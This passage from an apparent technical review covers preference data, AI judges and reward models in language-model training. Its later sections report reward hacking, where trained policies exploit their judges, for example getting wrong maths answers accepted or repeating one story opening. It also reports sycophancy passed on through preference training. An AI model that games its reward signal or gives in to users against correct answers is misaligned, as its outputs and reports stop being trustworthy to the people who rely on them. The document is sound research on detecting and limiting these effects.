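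## Which pairs of answers the judge is given

A stronger judge adds little when one answer is far better than the other, since most judges agree on such pairs. A developer who knows which answer is likely to be better may not need a judge.

### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the answers in a preference pair, which they call the delta, matters most. If so, a policy could learn from two answers that are both worse than its own.

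They first tried this with something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average before training:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

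Training the policy to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote towards three. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two taught it that more headings are better, and it ended up making almost every word a heading. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so nothing in it favours stopping at three. The experiment was a success, but it also shows that training on such pairs can push a trait too far.

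The same effect was much milder for general quality. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every answer from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its score to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

### Preference data without a judge

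The larger test modified the Tülu 3 recipe, in which GPT-4o rates answers from a pool of models. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter fine-tuned policy but dropped the judge, which had cost about $10,000. Instead, they took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised the policy's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for training on the original Tülu 3 data.

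Some of that gain may be ordinary learning from a better model. Qwen 2.5 3B was no stronger than the policy on average, at 57.5, but it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the policy rose from 31.2 to 42.6. Learning from a better model is less likely to explain the gain in instruction-following, because Qwen scored 64.0 on IFEval, below the policy's 71.3, and the policy still improved to 78.6. With Llama 3.2 models as the writers, the policy's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although the larger writer scored only 75.7. According to Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, imitating the weak answers instead cut the policy's score to 46.4.

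Labelling the Qwen pairs by model size worked fairly well. When GPT-4o relabelled them, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 for the one trained on the size rule's labels. Because only the labels changed and the answers stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the labels unusually well. Reversing nearly a fifth of them made little difference to the average, though the two policies differed on AlpacaEval 2.

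The Allen Institute for AI then used the method in *Olmo 3* (2025), its next family of open models. Training its reasoning model required preference pairs with written-out reasoning, which few open models could supply, so the researchers paired answers from Qwen3-32B with answers from Qwen3-0.6B. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 70.3 before this stage. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2, so answers from a much stronger model can stop being useful to imitate but still be useful in preference pairs. *Olmo 3* also cites Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), an open 3-billion-parameter model, as an earlier example of pairing answers from models of different reasoning ability.

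### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to find out how much the two answers in a pair need to differ in quality. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained policy improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, and wider gaps brought no further gain. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

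Improving the preferred answers helped little once they were about as good as the policy's own. Preferred answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the policy, gave smaller gains than the gap in quality between the two answers predicted. Training on the two datasets that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models made the policy worse. Both answers in these pairs were far better than the policy's, and DPO made the policy less likely to produce either. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour.

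The plateau may depend on the test. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used a 3-billion-parameter model to write the rejected reasoning and increasingly strong models to write the preferred reasoning. Gains on the kind of task used in training tapered off, but gains in science and coding kept growing. Model size can also be a poor guide to which answers to prefer. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

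### Why two weak models can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between two classes. In their set-up, each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° from the true direction, while teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° from it.

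Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's. The cosines of 54° and 72° are 0.59 and 0.31, so this difference has a component of 0.28 along the true direction. It stays positive whenever one teacher beats the other, however bad both are. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The student improves at first if

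$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap}$$

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers pushes the student further into its existing errors. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually tiny. For the student and teachers above, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training must also stop in time, because a student that moves too far ends up copying the teachers' errors.

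The random draw is the weak point, because language models learn from much the same text and share many tendencies, so their errors may be related to the policy's. A large and a small model may also differ in many ways besides quality.

### What else the policy learns from the gap

If one model writes all the preferred answers, anything that distinguishes its writing predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well. Suppose a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred writer's answers and $p_r$ of the other's. Guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

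$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, 75% of the labels can be predicted from the lists alone. More data from the same source doesn't help, just as it doesn't help with a judge's consistent biases.

In one set of experiments, pairs of models rewrote the answers in the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The original answers came from many models, and an AI judge supplied the preference labels. Training on the original data raised the policy's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the rewritten datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. In the data rewritten by the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the preferred answer was longer more than 80% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The data from the OLMo pairs had no such bias towards length but still trained poor policies. For one of those pairs, a simple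 classifier that saw only formatting ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one 83% of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier success of Geng and colleagues, whose Qwen pairs matched the judged OLMo 2 data, 55.0 to 54.8, when training the 7-billion-parameter model. Curci and colleagues used different writers and often smaller policies, and either difference could explain the conflict. They also drew answers from nine models, using the models' benchmark scores instead of a judge to choose the preferred answer. Three of four policies improved more than they had with single pairs, but all four remained well behind those trained on the judged data. The judged data had different answers as well as different labels, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to the judge alone.

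A fixed pair of models can also pass on traits that nobody would notice in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training on only the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B resulted in a rate of 35%, and reversing those pairs resulted in 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, yet the training data contained no clear examples of a model giving in.

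Pairs that GPT-4.1 chose from the answers of 23 models produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did. Blank and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of models that wrote the answers. A stronger judge probably wouldn't have caught the problem, since each pair looked harmless by itself.

### Where a stronger judge should matter

Delta learning works without a judge because the gap is wide enough for a crude rule to get most pairs right. A stronger judge should therefore be most useful on closer pairs, though not on the very closest. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea. Let the stronger judge pick the better answer with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in quality, and let the weaker judge be half as sensitive, with probability $\sigma(d/2)$:

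| Difference in quality | Stronger judge | Weaker judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 53% | 3 points |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 11 points |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% | 2 points |

When two answers are nearly identical, both judges are close to guessing. The stronger judge's advantage is largest when the difference between the answers is real but easy to miss.

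A direct test would train the same policy on pairs of a known closeness, once with each judge. The nearest thing is in *Olmo 3*, whose researchers tried to modernize their older preference data for a model that answers without lengthy reasoning. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and brought in stronger models to write the answers:

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
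|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Older data, judged by an older model | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer judge and stronger writers | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, always including weak models' answers | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 49.8 |

The newer judge and writers didn't raise the average score, although the chat score rose by 12 points. The researchers suspect that nearly all the answers were now good, which left little contrast between them. Deliberately adding bad answers fixed this. The judge and the writers changed together, so the experiment can't isolate GPT-4.1's contribution, but a better judge wasn't enough to make up for the lost contrast.

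Combining the judged pairs with the judge-free ones worked best, which *Olmo 3* interprets as a sign that models learn different things from each. However, more than two thirds of the improvement over the judge-free pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, so the evidence for combining them is narrower than the average score suggests.

Doubtful pairs are common in public datasets. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the answers in five public datasets with an independent reward model. In four, including the Tülu 3 data, its scores matched the label on only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches may be labelling errors and others near ties, and the reward model also makes mistakes. Djuhera and colleagues then filtered pairs by prompt quality, type of task and reward scores. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data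 and produced better policies.

### Pairs from the policy itself

Preference data is on-policy when the policy being trained, or a recent version of it, wrote the answers. Such pairs show what the policy actually does, so DPO can lower the probability of mistakes it often makes, which helps immediately. If DPO lowers the probability of an answer the policy would never have written, the policy's behaviour doesn't directly change, and any benefit has to come from generalization.

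*Tülu 3* compares three datasets built from the same prompts. In the first, models other than the fine-tuned policy wrote all the answers. In the second, the policy wrote one answer in every pair. The third mixed the two so that every model contributed equally. Including the policy's own answers raised the average benchmark score.

Other comparisons mostly agree, but the size of the benefit varies. *3D-Properties* (2024) found that DPO was most stable and worked best when both answers were on-policy. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), on-policy pairs always beat off-policy ones, though in one case only by 67.7 to 67.4, and combining the two did better still. The choice of outside model made a larger difference, with off-policy data for the same prompts scoring 65.9 when generated by Llama 3.3 70B and 57.2 when generated by Athene-70B. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy data helps mainly on tasks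 with a right answer, such as mathematics, and makes little difference to open-ended writing.

Performance also depends on how the policy's own answers are split between preferred and rejected. *AIR* (2025) started from a dataset in which half the answers were on-policy. Making all the preferred answers on-policy and all the rejected ones off-policy clearly hurt performance, and so did the reverse, though half the answers were still on-policy. The paper suggests that the policy learned to recognize its own style instead of quality, much as it can learn to recognize style when the answers come from a fixed pair of models.

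Two answers from the same policy share its style and ability, which removes many of these shortcuts but also tends to make the answers closer in quality. Two random answers from one model typically differ in quality by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 for answers from two models whose averages are 2 standard deviations apart. A developer can widen the gap between same-policy answers by sampling many (16 in the RISE experiment) and keeping the best and worst, but a judge then has to identify those two.

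Model size can't replace the judge here, because the same model wrote both answers. The developer of the strongest available model could still label that model's answers as preferred and a weaker model's as rejected. Geng and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, using a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family as the weaker one. The 8B model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, a gain small enough to be noise, though training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

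## How the choice of reward model changes the result

A reward model trained on a judge's labels can be less accurate than the judge. Even a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can train the policy more slowly than a less accurate one.

### What a distilled reward model loses

Lee and colleagues built all their reward models from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, whatever the size of the judge. The reward models trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels were less accurate than the labels, by 3.8 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpful dialogue and 2.4 on harmless dialogue. The drop for summaries is probably overstated, because the test of the labels left out pairs on which the annotators had been unsure.

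A larger loss can come from training the reward model on the wrong answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on labels from the same gold-standard judge. They varied only how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself:

| Training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
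|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model trained without any of the policy's answers did best on the other models' answers and worst on the policy's, which it would have to score. These figures are for the policy before reinforcement learning. As training changes the policy's answers, even a reward model trained on its initial answers becomes outdated.

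Using a judge's scores directly as the reward avoids distilling its preferences into a separate reward model, which can go stale as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Extra-Small score each summary from 1 to 10 during training, then compared the resulting policy with one trained using a reward model that had learned from the same judge's labels. Human raters preferred the policy trained on direct scores 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length.

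Part of live scoring's advantage may come from asking the judge to score one summary at a time instead of comparing two. This avoided PaLM 2 Extra-Small's strong position bias. A larger judge has less of this bias, so live scoring might help it less.

How the judge was used seems to have mattered more than its size. After the correction for length, the policy trained with the small judge scoring responses live beat the fine-tuned starting model 65% of the time, compared with 59% for policies trained with a reward model distilled from either judge's labels.

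### What the two routes cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair with GPT-4 would cost about six cents at 2023 prices, including judging the pair in both orders and writing a short rationale. Labelling their 92,000 pairs of summaries would therefore have cost about $5,500.

Live scoring needs many more verdicts than training a reward model does. Their reinforcement learning made eight passes over about 117,000 posts, so a judge that scored one summary per post on each pass would give about 935,000 scores. With a 500-token prompt and no written reasoning, GPT-4 would have cost about $14,000. Prices have since changed, but live scoring still needs more verdicts. A developer also has to pay for live scoring in every new run, whereas a finished reward model can be reused. GRPO widens the difference because it needs a score for every answer in a group.

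This is why Lee and colleagues used their smallest model as the live judge. But live scoring saves the time spent labelling pairs and training a reward model, so with a small judge it may well be the simpler choice.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because each update uses the difference between an answer's score and the average. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the variance of the scores given to the policy's own answers. They prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

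$$t \;\geq\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is measured at the start of training. The constant $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the policy's network. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer, and the actual time may be longer still.

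Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three answers with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Two reward models score them as follows:

| | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Initial gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.001 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 0.19 | 0.044 |

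The last column gives the rate of improvement for a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer. Model B ranks one pair incorrectly but improves the policy 40 times as fast, because it scores the best answer far above the others. Razin and colleagues prove that, in the extreme, a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly can improve it quickly.

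They then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. In addition to their five trained reward models, they made a sixth by compressing the gold-standard judge's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. It was 100% accurate but had a reward variance of 0.11, while the other five had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. True quality rose much more slowly with this reward model than with the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on an imperfect reward model also worked better than training on the gold-standard scores themselves.

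After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what a developer should expect, because they come from only six reward models, one of them built to prove the point. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because true quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and could then fall.

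The best reward model can also depend on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. The least accurate reward model had the highest reward variance, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but without a matching rise in true quality.

A strong judge that scores answers during training may give nearly every answer a 7 or an 8. This is less of a problem for DPO with hard labels, because the labels record only which of two answers scored higher, not by how much.

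### Whether GRPO removes the problem

GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a narrow spread should no longer slow training if the scores contain no noise. In the example, model A's scores become +1.22, 0 and −1.22, while model B's become +1.39, −0.93 and −0.46. Model A now improves the policy about 1.3 times as fast as model B.

Real scores contain noise. Suppose every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise variance is then 0.0025, nearly forty times the variance of model A's true scores, so almost everything GRPO magnifies is noise. The same noise barely affects model B. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the general result that, after normalization, the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

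Experiments suggest that the effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the type of reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when a learned reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that the division can help by acting as an adaptive step size, but its analysis assumes rewards that correctly mark an answer as right or wrong.

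Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying all rewards by a constant didn't change their results, probably because it also multiplied the noise. They report that their conclusions hold for GRPO too.

Normalization also can't help when all the scores in a group are identical. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial answers with a score of zero to a group in which every answer is correct. Adding one to a group of eight gives each correct answer a normalized score of +0.33, and adding eight gives +0.97. The larger scores did not lead to better performance. A developer needs a judge whose scores separate the policy's answers by more than the judge's noise, and a stronger judge is more useful if it does this.

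### Errors that speed up training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some mistakes by a reward model can help. They simulate a policy that often writes a fairly good answer worth 0.8 and rarely writes the best answer, worth 1. All its other answers are worth −1. With accurate rewards, the policy first settles on the fairly good answer and takes a long time to move on. This delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the reward model wrongly gives the fairly good answer −1, the policy goes straight to the best one.

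Judges that use rubrics give partial credit, which can affect what the policy learns. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting rules. When each rule earned half the reward and one was much easier than the other, the policy could end up learning only the easier rule. Rewarding only answers that followed both rules could teach it both. If the two rules were about equally easy, either scheme usually worked. A stronger judge that checks each rule more accurately would not solve this problem, because answers that followed only the easier rule would still earn half the reward.

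Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained three sizes of Google's T5 model to write long answers to factual questions. They varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. Moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones on relevance, factuality and completeness.

The paradox is less dramatic than it sounds, because the models that evaluated the policies could easily have misranked those of similar quality. These evaluators were right only 70–78% of the time, barely better than the most accurate reward models, at 69–77%. Reward variance may explain part of the result, since scores from the best-performing reward models varied more than those from the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, though less on factuality. Chen and colleagues also caution that they used one dataset,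 one family of policies and one reward model architecture. These results are not enough to conclude that a developer should look for a less accurate judge.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score, since training a policy with every candidate is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, paid for the full test with nine reward models. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model chose the preferred answer and ranked the others, and DPO then trained a separate policy on its choices. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the results:

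| Reward model | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| None (starting model) | 1178 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 |

The margins of error are about 10 points either way. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, did not improve the policy at all, and the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 clearly beat the 20-billion-parameter one. But the 44-point gap between the top and bottom policies means the top one would win only 56% of the time.

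Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of up to 0.80 with the policies' scores. It predicted best when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' scores. The human-preference test and the final evaluation both used votes from Chatbot Arena, so they measured the same kind of preference. DPO may also make accuracy look more important than it is in reinforcement learning, because DPO uses only which response the reward model scored higher, not the size of the difference.

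Malik and colleagues found a sharp difference between choosing answers and training on them. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 before training:

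| Base of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Very poor reward models trained poor policies, but above a benchmark score of about 50, a reward model's score no longer predicted how well its policy would perform. Nine reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

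Other studies find that the right benchmark depends on the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and GRPO. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark predicts policy performance better than other benchmarks do. Creators naturally test a benchmark on the tasks they designed it for, so these results are stronger evidence for matching the benchmark to the task than for using any one benchmark.

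Shang and colleagues had less success with a general measure. They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. Ignoring ranking errors that seemed unlikely to affect training usually improved the predictions, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026) studied judges that write out their reasoning and found that label accuracy was a weak predictor of policy performance. A score that also checked whether the reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance on one benchmark.

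### Reward models that share the policy's base

In the last row of Malik and colleagues' results, the reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the best at picking answers, yet PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Two other Llama-based reward models also did poorly. Tülu-based reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO did poorly too, but to a lesser extent.

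DPO does not seem to require the reward model and the policy to share a base model. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with the InternLM2 7B reward model beat the one trained with a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B by 28 points, even though the policy was also from the Llama family. The experiment ran DPO on a fixed set of answers, so the reward models never had to score the unfamiliar answers that a policy writes later in training.

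Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself. Their advice also supports distillation. A strong judge from any model family can label the pairs, and the developer can train a reward model on those labels, starting from the policy's own base model, as Lee and colleagues did for summaries.

### Larger reward models and judges

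Two recent experiments found clearer benefits from larger reward models than most earlier experiments did. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes and got the best chat results from the largest, with 72 billion parameters. Models trained with the 7-billion-parameter version tended to raise their scores by making answers longer. Training with the larger one also improved accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3%, though coding results differed by less than 1%.

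Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the size of live judges for creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter gold-standard judge first learned to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. Smaller judges learned from its labels, then compared pairs of fresh stories while online DPO trained the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave no reasoning, the gold-standard judge rated the results as follows:

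| Parameters of the live judge | Elo rating of the policy |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1467 |
| 8 billion | 1513 |
| 14 billion | 1630 |

The top and bottom policies are 163 Elo points apart, which on the usual scale means the top policy would beat the bottom one about 72% of the time. Larger judges continued to help even when they were much larger than the policy. In a line fitted to the runs without reasoning, each doubling of the judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 points, and each doubling of the policy's size with a gain of 176.

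This effect is much larger than those in Tülu 3 and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with live judges. One reason may be that the evaluation compared stories directly, instead of averaging benchmarks that preference training barely affects. Another may be that the evaluator had also taught the judges. A larger judge may have been a closer copy of the evaluator, which would raise the stories' ratings whether or not people preferred them.

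More accurate judges again did not always train better policies. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold standard more often than judges that did not, but they trained lower-rated policies in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the lower ratings. For one reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

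The gold-standard judge gave no reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges that also gave none. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained by a judge without reasoning in only 42 pairs. One of those highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line.

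## Models that exploit their judge, and evaluations that miss it

A policy that begins 94% of its stories with the same line is probably exploiting something that its judge overrates. This is reward hacking, which can cancel the benefit of a more accurate judge.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human verdicts throughout training would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels on about 90,000 pairs and then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score for the same answers climbed at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

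$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The early gain depends on $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how soon the reward model's errors catch up with it. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ was lower for larger ones. The peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a lower $\beta$ makes it later and higher. With $\alpha = 1$ and two invented values of $\beta$, the gains in quality are:

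| Distance $d$ from the start | Smaller reward model ($\beta = 0.5$) | Larger reward model ($\beta = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

The two reward models look equally good after a short run, but after a long one the policy trained with the smaller model has lost everything it gained. Many of the experiments that found little difference between judges used short runs, so they may understate how much a better judge helps in a long one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods have the same problem and fit the same formula, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of quality.

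Random errors alone wouldn't make quality fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. With equal variances, half of every gain is real and half is luck, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding length long after it stops helping.

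A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point but didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak quality at almost the same distance as the one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more.

More labels from the strong model also helped, but probably with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their theory puts the best achievable gain at roughly

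$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 pairs to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Doubling the labels would justify about 0.7 more units of KL divergence, and a policy that moved further would risk fitting the reward model's errors. The predicted curve fitted well, even when noise flipped a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues tested it by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model. A policy that changes as it trains can reach answers that such a test never includes.

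Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold once models could, a limitation that matters more now.

### Larger judges reduce the damage

Size also helps general-purpose judges that follow a prompt. Wang trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using seven judges that gave a verdict without reasoning. The policy solved 33% of held-out problems at the start. The middle column shows how far the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers moved from its starting level towards 100%:

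| Judge | Rise in acceptance of wrong answers | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 21% |

In every model family, the policy exploited the larger judge less. Family mattered about as much as size, since OLMo 2 7B did no better than Qwen2.5 3B. The larger judges did less harm, but none improved the policy. Rewarding correct answers with the same recipe didn't clearly improve this small policy either, so the experiment was unlikely to show a benefit from any judge.

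Wang also asked whether it is the judge's own ability that matters or its lead over the policy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, yet the smaller policy fooled its judge 2.6 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's own ability is what matters, although twelve combinations of judge and policy were too few to settle the question.

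### Strong labels passed through a weaker judge

A developer who can't afford to use a strong judge during training can use it to teach a cheaper one. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on scores from a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of the models learned to give a score without writing out any reasoning first. Others learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for coming close to its scores. Liu and colleagues used the resulting judges to train policies built from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B for up to 1,200 steps, then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

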